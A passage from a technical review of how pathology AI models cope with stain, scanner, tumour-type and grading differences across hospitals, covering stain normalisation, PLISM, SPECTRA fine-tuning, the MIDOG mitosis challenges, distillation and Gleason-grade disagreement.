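| Red | 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.411 | 99 |
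| Green | 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.717 | 49 |
| Blue | 0.29 × 0.6 + 0.11 × 0.3 = 0.207 | 158 |

The result is purple. Software reverses this calculation to get the two amounts from the three brightness values, but to do so it needs S, which varies with the dye recipe and the scanner.

The Macenko method estimates S from the slide itself. It discards nearly transparent pixels and treats the optical densities of each remaining pixel as a point in three-dimensional space. Mixtures of two dyes lie close to a plane, which the method finds by singular value decomposition. Within the plane, the points form a fan, with almost pure haematoxylin at one edge and almost pure eosin at the other. The directions of these edges become the columns of S.

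The Vahadane method instead searches for S and C together, by minimising

½ ‖OD − S × C‖² + λ × (sum of all dye amounts)

with no negative values allowed in either matrix, since a pixel cannot contain less than no dye. The second term favours solutions in which each pixel contains mostly one dye, as is usually the case in tissue.

### Making slides alike

Stain normalisation keeps the pattern of dye in a slide but replaces the stain colours and overall strength with those of a reference slide. If the most strongly stained pixels contain 1.2 units of haematoxylin on the new slide and 1.8 on the reference, the software multiplies all haematoxylin amounts by 1.5, so the pixel above goes from 0.6 to 0.9 units. If the columns of S stay the same, the pixel's red, green and blue values become 63, 30 and 130, a darker purple.

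*Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes an experiment in which Bautista and colleagues classified parts of H&E images as nuclei, cytoplasm, red blood cells or background. Correcting the stain raised accuracy from 62% to 97% for cytoplasm and from 71% to 83% for nuclei.

But the method treats any difference in stain strength as coming from the laboratory. Tumour nuclei often contain extra DNA and take up more haematoxylin. If a tumour slide reaches 1.8 units for this reason and the reference reaches only 1.2, normalisation multiplies all the slide's haematoxylin values by two thirds and removes a real sign of disease. Normalisation also doesn't correct differences in sharpness and file compression, which helps explain why Howard and colleagues could still recognise hospitals in greyscale images.

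### Making training slides more varied

Stain augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images so that a model learns to ignore colour differences. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared augmentation with normalisation on four tasks, including finding metastases and dividing cells. They trained networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on slides with different staining, mostly from other centres.

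In one of their augmentation methods, Tellez and colleagues used the optical-density model to separate the dyes with a fixed matrix. The method then changed the amount of each dye at random, by up to 5% in a light version and 20% in a strong one, and converted the result back to an ordinary image. They also built a new kind of normaliser by training a network to restore the original colours of heavily recoloured images. They concluded that developers should always use colour augmentation, and that leaving out normalisation reduced accuracy only slightly.

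Colour augmentation works only if the random colours cover those in the new hospital's slides. Ochi and colleagues note that the right amount of variation is hard to choose, because small changes do little and large ones produce unnatural images that can reduce accuracy.

The 2019 advice also applied to networks trained end to end. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, point out that augmentation has less influence on today's systems, where the encoder stays frozen. Developers can get around this by training small additions to the encoder. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, did this with strong augmentation, and the adapted models' embeddings showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from.

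### PLISM: 13 stains on seven scanners

Real slides with different stains show changes that random recolouring may miss. Ochi and colleagues created PLISM, a public collection of such slides. Each slide carries small pieces of 46 types of human tissue, including tumours. The researchers tried 64 staining protocols and kept 13. For each of six groups of haematoxylin solutions, they chose the protocol that made blue and pink most distinct and the one that made them most similar. The thirteenth was their laboratory's routine protocol. They scanned the 13 slides on seven machines and aligned the resulting 91 images so that each tile has a counterpart in every other image.

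Paired tiles with different stains come from neighbouring sections, so they share the same general tissue structure but not exactly the same cells, unlike pairs from different scanners, which show the same cells. After alignment, matching landmarks on neighbouring sections were still a median of 43 µm apart, several times the width of a typical nucleus.

Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) used PLISM to test the small network H0-mini and found it much more robust to changes in stain and scanner than other leading models. Kömen and colleagues note that such a test leaves out differences in fixation, section thickness and slide quality.

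### Fine-tuning with SPECTRA

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) uses PLISM for training. Its method, SPECTRA, trains additions inside each foundation model that total less than 5% of the model's size.

At each training step, SPECTRA takes the same 900 tissue locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each tile from one combination, the model has to find its counterpart among the 900 tiles from the other. The loss has much the same form as the tile loss of Henriksen and colleagues, but with 899 wrong candidates instead of five. The wrong candidates all have the same stain and scanner as the right tile, so the model can't use either to identify the match. The training doesn't require diagnoses.

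The table gives each model's results in the matching test, before and after fine-tuning. The test used the 41 combinations that included at least one of the two scanners and three stains kept out of training. Guessing among the 256 tiles would succeed 0.4% of the time:

| Model | Correct match, different scanner | Correct match, different stain |
|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 97.8% → 99.5% | 83.0% → 91.5% |
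| UNI2-h | 93.9% → 99.7% | 76.1% → 91.3% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 86.8% → 99.5% | 68.2% → 91.2% |
| Phikon-v2 | 85.8% → 99.5% | 69.6% → 89.7% |
| Virchow2 | 85.4% → 99.1% | 69.6% → 90.3% |
| Virchow | 75.8% → 99.7% | 59.7% → 93.1% |
| Midnight-12k | 75.2% → 99.1% | 56.0% → 88.3% |

### Is stain harder to handle than scanner?

In the table, a change of stain seems to affect models more than a change of scanner, but researchers cannot confirm this with PLISM because some of the errors across stains must come from the different cells in neighbouring sections. To find out how many, they would need two neighbouring sections with the same stain, scanned on the same machine, and PLISM has only one section per protocol.

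The stains in PLISM are also more extreme than the scanners. Two protocols leave the slide in haematoxylin for about 24 hours, which Ochi and colleagues consider impractical in a clinic. At least one of these protocols appears in 46 of the 171 stain comparisons used for the table. Four of the seven scanners are Hamamatsu models and two are Leica models, so 21 of the 73 scanner comparisons involve two machines from the same manufacturer.

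The improvement after fine-tuning is more informative, because the neighbouring sections differed just as much before it as after. Midnight-12k's success rate across stains rose by 32 percentage points, so the differences between cells cannot alone have caused the earlier errors. This gain may still overstate the effect of stain, because the model's training included the same tissue locations.

Whether colour varies more between stains or between scanners depends on how it is measured. Schoenpflug and colleagues left out the two 24-hour protocols and measured the angle between the two dyes' columns in the stain matrix. This angle is larger when blue and pink are more distinct. It varied about twice as much between stains as between scanners, with standard deviations of 3.7° and 1.9°. The strength of the stain varied slightly more between scanners than between stains, with values of 0.56 and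 0.47 for haematoxylin.

In a British experiment, the scanner influenced colour more than the laboratory did. For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut neighbouring sections from 14 soft tissue tumours and sent one section of each tumour to each of 30 hospital laboratories, which stained them by their usual methods. The researchers scanned the slides on three machines and plotted the stain colours of sample tiles, which grouped mainly by scanner, not laboratory. Within each diagnosis, UNI2-h's embeddings also grouped by scanner, with no visible grouping by laboratory. Thirty overlapping groups are harder to see in a plot than three, so the laboratories may still have had some effect. Their routine stains also probably differed less than the protocols in PLISM, which Ochi and colleagues had chosen for contrast. The relative size of the two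 shifts therefore depends on the stains and scanners compared.

### Effects of SPECTRA on other tasks

Fine-tuning could make a model better at matching tiles but worse at recognising disease, so the researchers also tested the fine-tuned models on other benchmarks. On 38 slide-level tasks from CPTAC, a cancer collection, the average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. UNI2-h had the highest average after fine-tuning, at 0.698. Predictions of gene activity from tissue images also improved on average for all seven models, but the gains were small and, for Virchow, no larger than the variation between training runs.

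The averages hide some consistent losses. All seven models became better at predicting the tumour's immune class in lung adenocarcinoma but worse at predicting tumour grade in squamous cell lung cancer, where Virchow's AUC fell from 0.682 to 0.606. SPECTRA treats neighbouring sections as if they were identical, so it may teach a model to ignore some of the fine cell details that grading partly depends on. The researchers recognise this risk, but their experiments do not test whether it caused the losses.

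Accuracy also fell on a task with 32 cancer types from TCGA. Across the seven models and three kinds of classifier, the F1 score dropped in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. The models may have lost useful biological information, or they may have stopped relying on hospital signatures. Site-preserved cross-validation would help distinguish these explanations, because the drop should largely disappear under it if the models had only stopped relying on hospital signatures.

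Much of the increase in calibration error came from two small sets of breast images. On BRACS, the source of the Granada example, the error rose for five of the seven models, by 2 to 14 percentage points. On BACH, UNI2-h's error rose from 8% to 23%, but that set has only 132 test images. Without BRACS, the average error rose only for Midnight-12k and UNI2-h. The effect may therefore be limited to certain tasks.

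### A similar method without a published recipe

In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models, with results similar to SPECTRA's. Their version of Phikon-v2 reached a mean PathoROB index of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for SPECTRA's version and 0.47 for the original. SPECTRA's figure is somewhat inflated because its developers tuned their models to that index.

Filiot and colleagues also reported higher average scores for all ten models on a set of slide-level tasks. A few models, such as GenBio-PathFM on gene activity, did slightly worse on other benchmarks. After fine-tuning, H-Optimus-0 matched tiles from different scanners about eight layers earlier. Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting only the final embeddings can reduce the scanner's effect but not eliminate it.

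Other researchers cannot yet reproduce this work. According to the SPECTRA study, as of September 2026 the preprint had no methods section and did not specify the training data, loss or settings. Waiv, the company behind the method, has released two of the ten models for non-commercial research. Its description says the recipe makes models insensitive to factors such as scanner and laboratory, but does not explain how. SPECTRA's developers have published their training code, so others can check it or apply it to new models.

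### Sarcomas from dozens of hospitals

Adding varied slides to the training data of the small network on top is simpler than changing the foundation model. Chai and colleagues tested this on 14 diagnoses, made up of sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. They trained seven models on 835 slides from one London hospital, then tested them on 280 other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from an archive that covered 74 hospitals. One type of scanner had digitised all of them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses:

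| Model | One hospital | Many hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

All seven models did significantly worse on the varied slides. ResNet-50, the only one that was not a pathology foundation model, had the largest drop. Staining is a likely cause, but these slides also came from different patients, and other hospitals may have fixed and cut the tissue differently. The sections that Chai and colleagues sent to 30 laboratories would better isolate the effect of staining, but they used those to compare colours and embeddings, not to measure accuracy.

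The researchers then added 121 slides from the varied archive to the training set. Accuracy on the varied test slides improved significantly for UNI2-h, CONCHv1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet-50, but not for Virchow, TITAN or PRISM. UNI2-h, CONCHv1.5 and Path Foundation became slightly less accurate on slides from the original hospital. The additions made the training set 14% larger, and the researchers did not compare this with adding 121 slides from the London hospital, so some of the benefit may come from having more examples. Even so, 121 slides is a small number to collect for such an improvement.

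In a separate test, the researchers trained each model on slides from one of three scanners and tested it on slides from the original scanner type. UNI2-h and TITAN did about equally well whichever scanner the training slides came from, while CONCHv1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet-50 were noticeably less accurate when the training and test scanners differed.

### Simulating a measured stain

Schoenpflug and colleagues avoided the problem of different cells by recolouring the same slides. Unlike random augmentation, their protocol uses stains measured on real slides, in three steps:

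1. They measured the colour and strength of both dyes for 77 combinations of stain and scanner in PLISM, again without the 24-hour protocols. From these they chose four extremes: the palest and strongest stains, and those with the most similar and most distinct blue and pink.
2. They measured the same properties on each slide in the test set, using the Macenko method.
3. They separated the dyes on each slide, recombined them to match each of the four extremes, and ran the models on the results.

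They applied this to 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect, from colorectal cancer slides. They had trained 300 of these on TCGA, 100 for each of three foundation models, with varied settings and slightly different sets of hospitals. The other six were public. The test slides came from 738 patients in the SurGen collection.

On the original slides, the AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, depending on the model. The simulated stains usually changed it very little, but some models lost much more:

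| Stain | Models with their highest AUC here | Median change in AUC | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | – | – |
| Palest | 30 | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Strongest | 127 | +0.001 | 0.044 |
| Most distinct colours | 51 | −0.001 | 0.032 |
| Most similar colours | 33 | −0.006 | 0.078 |

The difference between a model's best and worst AUC across the five conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate models tended to vary slightly less, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so a developer cannot judge robustness from accuracy alone.

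Only ten models had both an AUC above 0.90 on the original slides and a variation below 0.03. Seven used UNI2-h, two used H-Optimus-1 and none used Virchow2, although Virchow2 has a much higher PathoROB index than UNI2-h. The tenth was a public model built on CTransPath, an older and less robust encoder. Its developers had trained the network on top of the encoder with slides from more than 13,000 patients in 16 groups. Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest that this training compensated for the weaker encoder, which would fit the sarcoma study's finding that varied training slides help. The exact list of ten is less certain, because the researchers selected and measured the models on the same patients, and the AUCs of the best models had margins of error of about 0.04.

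These small average changes may also understate the effect of staining in practice. As in the scanner experiments, a uniform shift in scores would not change the AUC. The simulation omits differences in fixation, thickness and focus, and it is less realistic for blood, dead tissue and pigment because their colours do not fit the two-dye model.

Schoenpflug and colleagues recommend that a hospital measure how much staining varies across its routine slides and test a model at the extremes before using it. If the model fails there, adjusting the staining protocol is usually cheaper than replacing the scanner.

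## Counting dividing cells across scanners and tumour types

Scanners and stains change how tissue looks, but a different tumour type changes the tissue itself, so its cells may have sizes and shapes absent from a model's training data. Much of the evidence on this comes from the task of counting mitotic figures. These are dividing cells, which pathologists recognise on an H&E slide by their dark, condensed chromosomes.

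Tumours with many dividing cells tend to be more aggressive, so the count helps determine a tumour's grade and the patient's treatment. Pathologists usually count in the 2 mm² of tumour where dividing cells seem most common, and grading systems set cut-offs for this count. In US guidelines for breast cancer, the highest cut-off is 15. A miscount can lead to treatment that is needlessly harsh or insufficient.

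A region of 2 mm² has about 32 million pixels at 40×, and a typical mitotic figure is only about 30 pixels wide. Most of the breast cancer regions collected for *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) had 20 mitotic figures or fewer. Dying cells, unusually dark nuclei and inflammatory cells can look very similar to mitotic figures. *A deep learning framework deploying segment anything to detect pan-cancer mitotic figures* adds that mitotic figures differ from one another, because a cell changes shape through the four phases of division and some divisions are abnormal.

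### New scanners: MIDOG 2021

In the Mitosis Domain Generalization (MIDOG) challenges, teams submit software that the organisers run on hidden test images. The first challenge, in 2021, used only human breast cancers from one Dutch hospital. The training set had 200 tumours, 50 imaged on each of four scanners, but the organisers withheld the labels for one scanner. The test set had 80 other tumours, 20 imaged on each of four scanners, two of which were not used for the training set.

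The winning team reached an F1 of 0.748. During training, it had mixed the colours of different images by exchanging their low spatial frequencies, which carry colour and broad shading, while keeping the high frequencies, which carry the outlines of cells. The table compares its results with those of a simple baseline that used only standard augmentation:

| Test scanner | Role in training | Winner's F1 | Baseline's F1 |
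|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | Images and labels | 0.793 | 0.687 |
| Leica GT 450 | Images only | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| 3DHistech Panoramic 1000 | None | 0.781 | 0.657 |
| Hamamatsu 2.0RS | None | 0.634 | 0.606 |

The winner did almost as well on one new scanner as on the fully familiar one, but much worse on the other. Eleven of the 12 teams whose results Aubreville and colleagues compared also did worse on the Hamamatsu 2.0RS than on the Hamamatsu XR. Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason. The organisers suggest that the 2.0RS's image quality may make mitoses harder for anyone to see, and each scanner's images came from a different set of only 20 patients.

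### New tumours and species: MIDOG 2022

*Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) describes the next edition, which added other tumour types. The labelled training data covered human breast cancer and neuroendocrine tumours, and canine lung cancer, lymphoma and mast cell tumours. Teams also received unlabelled human melanomas. The test set had ten tumours of each of ten types, from humans, dogs and cats.

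The winning entry had an F1 of 0.764. It averaged 0.82 on the two tumour types that also appeared in the training data (melanoma and mast cell tumours, both imaged on a different scanner than in training) and 0.74 on the other eight. Some tumours are harder than others regardless of training, so this difference doesn't reflect the shift alone. The winner's lowest score was 0.65, on human astrocytoma, a brain tumour.

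The organisers restained the test slides with an antibody that marks dividing cells and used the stain to make a second set of labels. Two of their experts, working from the H&E images, scored 0.736 and 0.700 against these labels, so an F1 of about 0.75 is close to expert level.

Aubreville and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the teams' results. F1 was 0.063 lower for cats than for dogs, 0.052 lower for tumours with long, thin cells than for tumours whose cells grow in clusters, and 0.047 lower for a new scanner than for the most common scanner in the test. The training set had no cats, no tumours with long, thin cells, and no slides from the new scanner or its laboratory. These effects are hard to separate because the new scanner had digitised only brain tumours, and the tumour with the lowest scores overall, a feline sarcoma, combined a new species with a new cell shape.

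The organisers' 2021 detector, trained on breast cancer alone, had an F1 of 0.513 on the new test set, while a similar detector trained on the 2022 data reached 0.714. The older detector failed on canine breast cancer (0.23) and feline lymphoma (0.08). Four of its five lowest scores were on tumours from the same Vienna laboratory, so the way that laboratory prepares slides might explain the low scores better than species does. The scanner model can't explain them, because the older detector scored 0.74 on human bladder cancers from Germany that were scanned on the same scanner model. The newer detector, whose training data included other tumours from Vienna, scored between 0.66 and 0.77 on the four Vienna tumour types.

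### Scanner or tumour type?

The organisers later released an extended training set, MIDOG++, with 503 tumours of seven types and 11,937 mitotic figures. Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, used it to train detectors on one tumour type at a time, on six of the seven, and on all seven. The table gives the F1 for each type of test tumour. The second column averages the six detectors that were each trained on one other type:

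| Test tumour | Trained on this type only | Trained on one other type | Trained on the six other types | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (human) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Neuroendocrine tumour (human) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Melanoma (human) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Lung cancer (canine) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Lymphoma (canine) | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
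| Mast cell tumour (canine) | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Soft tissue sarcoma (canine) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The score of a detector trained on a single tumour type fell by 0.24 on average when it was tested on another type. A detector trained on six types scored only 0.05 lower on the seventh than one trained on all seven. Neuroendocrine tumours were difficult even for detectors trained on them, so the low scores on them are weak evidence of domain shift.

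The organisers concluded from such results that tumour type matters more than the scanner. That probably holds for a detector trained on one tumour type, but the evidence is weaker for detectors with varied training data. The 2021 winner, trained on several scanners, lost an average of about 0.09 on two new ones, more than the average loss on a new tumour type. The largest loss was 0.16 both for a new scanner (the Hamamatsu 2.0RS) and for a new tumour type (canine lymphoma). The two experiments used different detectors, and the tumour types in MIDOG++ also differ in laboratory and scanner, so both comparisons are approximate.

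The effect of species is even harder to isolate. De Souza (2026), in *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift*, points out that no tumour type in MIDOG++ occurs in both humans and dogs, and that the two species' slides went through almost entirely different scanners. Canine and feline lymphoma allow a better comparison. The detector trained only on canine lymphoma reached an F1 of 0.62 on feline lymphoma, while most of the other single-tumour detectors did badly on it. Removing canine lymphoma from the mixed training set also made the results on feline lymphoma considerably worse, even though lung cancers from the same laboratory and scanner remained. Lymphoma cells are unusually small, and their size seems to matter more than whether they come from a cat or a dog.

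When the detector was trained without canine lymphoma, its F1 on that tumour fell from 0.73 to 0.57. Much of this loss came from using a threshold set on other tumours. Aubreville and colleagues also measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. It was 0.71 without canine lymphoma in training and 0.69 with it, so the detector ranked candidates about equally well in both cases.

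De Souza measured the effect on counts using a similar detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5. On lymphomas absent from training, the detector counted 41% as many mitoses as the experts had marked, an average shortfall of 42 per tumour. It counted 93% as many on melanomas and 113% as many on soft tissue sarcomas, so a pathologist could not correct these counts with a single factor.

### From selected regions to whole slides

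In the first two challenges, a pathologist chose each region for its many mitoses and good image quality. A hospital that wants software to find the part of a tumour with the most mitoses has to run it on the whole slide, most of which contains none. Training makes this prior shift larger. For the MIDOG++ detectors, half of the training patches from any region with mitoses came from near a mitosis.

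Suppose a detector finds 60% of mitoses and produces 0.8 false positives per mm². These are roughly the values implied by de Souza's results for breast cancer. A selected 2 mm² region contains 12 mitoses, and the whole piece of tissue, 15 mm square, contains 60:

| | Selected region | Whole slide | Whole slide, higher false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 2 mm² | 225 mm² | 225 mm² |
| False positives per mm² | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.46 |
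| Mitoses found | 7.2 | 36 | 36 |
| False positives | 1.6 | 180 | 554 |
| Share of detections that are right | 82% | 17% | 6% |

The detector is equally good in the first two columns, which differ only in how rare mitoses are. In the last column, the false-positive rate is 208% higher, the increase that the MIDOG 2025 organisers found in the most difficult parts of slides.

False positives spread evenly over the slide would do little harm to the grade, which depends on the 2 mm² with the most dividing cells. In this example, the true hotspot yields about nine detections and an average region elsewhere yields about two. Clustered false positives are more dangerous. If an area of dying tissue produces five per mm², it yields ten in 2 mm², which is more than the true hotspot, so the software selects that area instead.

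*Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports how detectors performed on such areas in the 2025 challenge. The test set had 365 regions from 122 human, canine and feline tumours of 12 types. It included the usual hotspots, randomly chosen regions, and regions a pathologist picked because they were full of look-alikes, ink, folds or blur. The organisers released no new training set for detection because MIDOG++ and other public collections were already available.

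The best of 18 teams reached an F1 of 0.740. This is slightly below the winning scores of 2021 and 2022, but the tests differ too much for the three scores to show a trend. Most detectors worked reliably in hotspots, but the false-positive rate rose by 208% in the difficult regions. These regions contained tissue types and image defects that earlier training sets had largely left out. They also had few dividing cells, but that alone would not cause such a rise.

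*Team Westwood Solution for MIDOG 2025 Challenge* (Xu, 2025) describes the seventh-placed entry and reports an F1 of 0.73 in hotspots, 0.66 in random regions and 0.53 in difficult ones. The rarity of mitoses explains part of this decline. Tumour type made a larger difference, with F1 ranging from 0.39 on the worst type to 0.80 on the best.

Combining several models raised F1 by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the challenge. Averaging one model's predictions over altered copies of an image did not help noticeably.

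### Making large models small enough to use

Many detectors first find candidate cells, then classify each one as mitotic or not. Foundation models do well at the second stage, especially after low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the model's large weight matrices unchanged and adds to each a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 16, developers train 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

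Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025; journal version 2026) that adapting foundation models with LoRA worked better than training a simple probe on their frozen embeddings. The adapted models did nearly as well with 10% of the training data as with all of it. LoRA also almost closed the performance gap between familiar and unseen tumour types for the newest models.

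But these models are slow, and a whole slide can contain thousands of candidates. H-optimus-0 classifies 80 cells per second on a workstation graphics card, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, classifies 23,000. Distillation, the method behind H0-mini, trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, November 2026) tested whether the student also inherits the teacher's robustness to new scanners.

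One study used the 150 breast cancers in MIDOG++, whose images came from three scanners, and held out one scanner at a time. The models had to distinguish 1,721 mitoses from 2,714 look-alikes. The four teacher models were foundation models adapted with LoRA, and their F1 scores on the held-out scanner were between 0.77 and 0.81.

Distillation improved the students' ranking of cells much more than their classifications. ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.872 on the new scanner when trained on expert labels alone, and between 0.879 and 0.894 when distilled, depending on the teacher, but its F1 hardly changed. As in the rescanning experiments, the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, in a direction that depended on the scanner. On one new scanner, a distilled ResNet-18 called 21% of the cells mitoses when the true share was 35%. On another, it called 58% mitoses when the true share was 38%,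 so no single adjustment to the threshold would have corrected both.

Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a separate correction for each scanner, using the teacher's predictions on unlabelled images. If z is the student's raw score for a cell, σ converts scores to probabilities, and q is the teacher's probability for the same cell, they chose the offset b that minimises

−Σ [ q × log σ(z + b) + (1 − q) × log(1 − σ(z + b)) ]

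At the minimum, the student's corrected probabilities have the same average as the teacher's. The offset leaves the AUC unchanged. The student then uses the teacher's threshold. Five images were enough to bring F1 within 0.005 of the F1 at the best threshold chosen with expert labels.

Two further repairs change the network itself. ResNet-18 rescales its internal values with averages and spreads stored during training (batch normalisation), and the researchers recalculated these from the new scanner's images. They also tried retraining the student on unlabelled images from the new scanner, with the teacher's answers as labels. The table shows F1 on the new scanner, averaged over the three scanners, with H-optimus-0 as the teacher. ConvNeXt-T is a somewhat larger student without batch normalisation:

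| Model | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert labels only | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Distilled | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Distilled, with offset | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Distilled, with offset and recalculated averages | 0.777 | – |
| Distilled and retrained on new images | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Teacher | 0.814 | 0.814 |

For ConvNeXt-T, the offset alone recovered almost as much as retraining did. The retrained version came within 0.01 of the teacher and was 98 times as fast. Most of the benefit of retraining came from the new images rather than the teacher. Retraining on the same images without any foundation model brought ResNet-18 to 0.769 and ConvNeXt-T to 0.775.

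Corrections in this experiment also performed poorly when they assumed the wrong kind of shift. Methods that estimate a new prevalence from the student's scores treated the scanner's effect as a change in the share of mitoses. On the scanner where 35% of the cells were mitoses, they estimated 4% to 9%, and ResNet-18's average F1 over the three scanners fell from 0.725 without correction to between 0.52 and 0.55. Forcing the student to call the same share of cells positive as before worked well for ResNet-18 when the share of mitoses stayed similar. When the researchers removed mitoses until only 20% of the cells were positive, this method gave an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the teacher-based offset.

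The offset helps little if the teacher's threshold is poor. One UNI teacher had an unusually low threshold and classified too many cells as mitoses, and its offset raised ResNet-18's F1 by only 0.004. The test was also much easier than a whole slide in one respect, since 39% of the cells were mitoses and the simulated changes lowered that share to no less than 20%. Gao and colleagues have not tested the offset on the candidates from a whole slide, where true mitoses would be far rarer.

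## Grading prostate biopsies in other countries

The MIDOG organisers could check their labels with an antibody that marks dividing cells, but prostate cancer grades have no comparable check. Pathologists grade the cancer by judging how the tumour's glands are arranged, and two experienced pathologists can give the same biopsy different grades. A model can therefore disagree with a new hospital's labels even when the images look exactly like those it was trained on.

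### Gleason grades and weighted kappa

Pathologists sort prostate cancer into Gleason patterns, from separate glands (pattern 3) through fused or poorly formed ones (pattern 4) to single invading cells (pattern 5). A Gleason score gives the main pattern first, so 3+4 means mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4. The scores fall into five grade groups:

| Grade group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3+3 |
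| 2 | 3+4 |
| 3 | 4+3 |
| 4 | Any total of 8 |
| 5 | Any total of 9 or 10 |

The border between groups 1 and 2 matters most for treatment, because patients in group 1 can often choose active surveillance (regular monitoring without immediate treatment), while guidelines favour treating higher grades.

Researchers usually measure agreement on grades with quadratically weighted kappa. Each biopsy receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between its two grades, with benign tissue counted as grade 0. Neighbouring grades cost 1, grades two apart cost 4, and so on. Then:

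kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The chance penalty assumes that each grader keeps the same proportions of grades but assigns them at random. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases, so kappas from hospitals with different patients are not directly comparable. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model's kappa on slides from Iraqi Kurdistan was 0.87 overall but 0.64 for cancers alone, because benign slides are easier to agree on. Kappa can also rise while accuracy falls. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* (2026) lists an Indian system with 89.4% accuracy and a kappa of 0.92 on internal data, but 85.3%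 and 0.96 on Dutch slides.

### Same tissue, different grade

Flach, Willemse and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, compared the grades that 40 Dutch laboratories gave to 35,258 patients. The share of cancers in grade group 1 ranged from 19.7% to 44.3% across laboratories. In a subset with more clinical data, adjusting for age, blood test results and the number of biopsies did not reduce the variation. Pathologists within the same laboratory also differed, and at one laboratory their shares ranged from 21.6% to 67.5%.

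Such disagreement produces a posterior shift, a change in P(Y|X), and Jahanifar and colleagues name Gleason grading as a typical case. The shift can also arise over time as grading rules change. *Grading Evolution and Contemporary Prognostic Biomarkers of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* describes a major revision in 2005, and another followed in 2014, so an old report may give a grade that the same slide would not receive today.

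Suppose hospitals A and B receive identical digital copies of 100 cancer biopsies. In 40 of them, a few glands are slightly irregular. The pathologist at A counts these glands as pattern 3, and the pathologist at B counts them as pattern 4. A model trained at A has learned A's convention perfectly:

| Biopsies | Number | Grade group at A | Grade group at B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly pattern 3 only | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
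| A few irregular glands | 40 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clearly some pattern 4 | 35 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At A, the model's kappa is 1. At B, it disagrees on 40 biopsies, so the average penalty is 0.40. The model puts 35% of the biopsies in group 2 and B's pathologist puts 75% there, which gives a chance penalty of 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25, or 0.575. Kappa is then 1 − 0.40/0.575, or 0.30. By B's labels, the model undergrades 40 of the 75 cancers in group 2.

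Stain normalisation cannot fix this, because the images are already identical. The model gives one answer per image, but the two hospitals grade 40 of the images differently. Recolouring could improve agreement at B only by making the model mistake irregular glands for clear pattern 4, which would reduce agreement at A.

Local recalibration can help if the model also outputs a score. Suppose its score for pattern 4 is 0.1 for the first group of biopsies, 0.4 for the disputed ones and 0.8 for the last group. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces A's grades, and 0.3 reproduces B's. B has to grade some of its own slides to find that threshold. If B's pathologist upgraded some kinds of gland and downgraded others, a single threshold might not work, and the model would need retraining on B's labels. Both methods only make the model agree with B, whose convention may not be the better guide to treatment.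 Muhammad Ali and colleagues argue that researchers must eventually test such models against patients' outcomes.

Consensus labels make the reference less dependent on one person. If three pathologists choose between two grades, and each independently departs from a shared convention on 20% of borderline biopsies, their majority vote departs from it on only 10.4%. But voting cannot remove a convention that all three share. Researchers have to give two panels the same slides to find out whether they use different conventions.

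### The PANDA challenge

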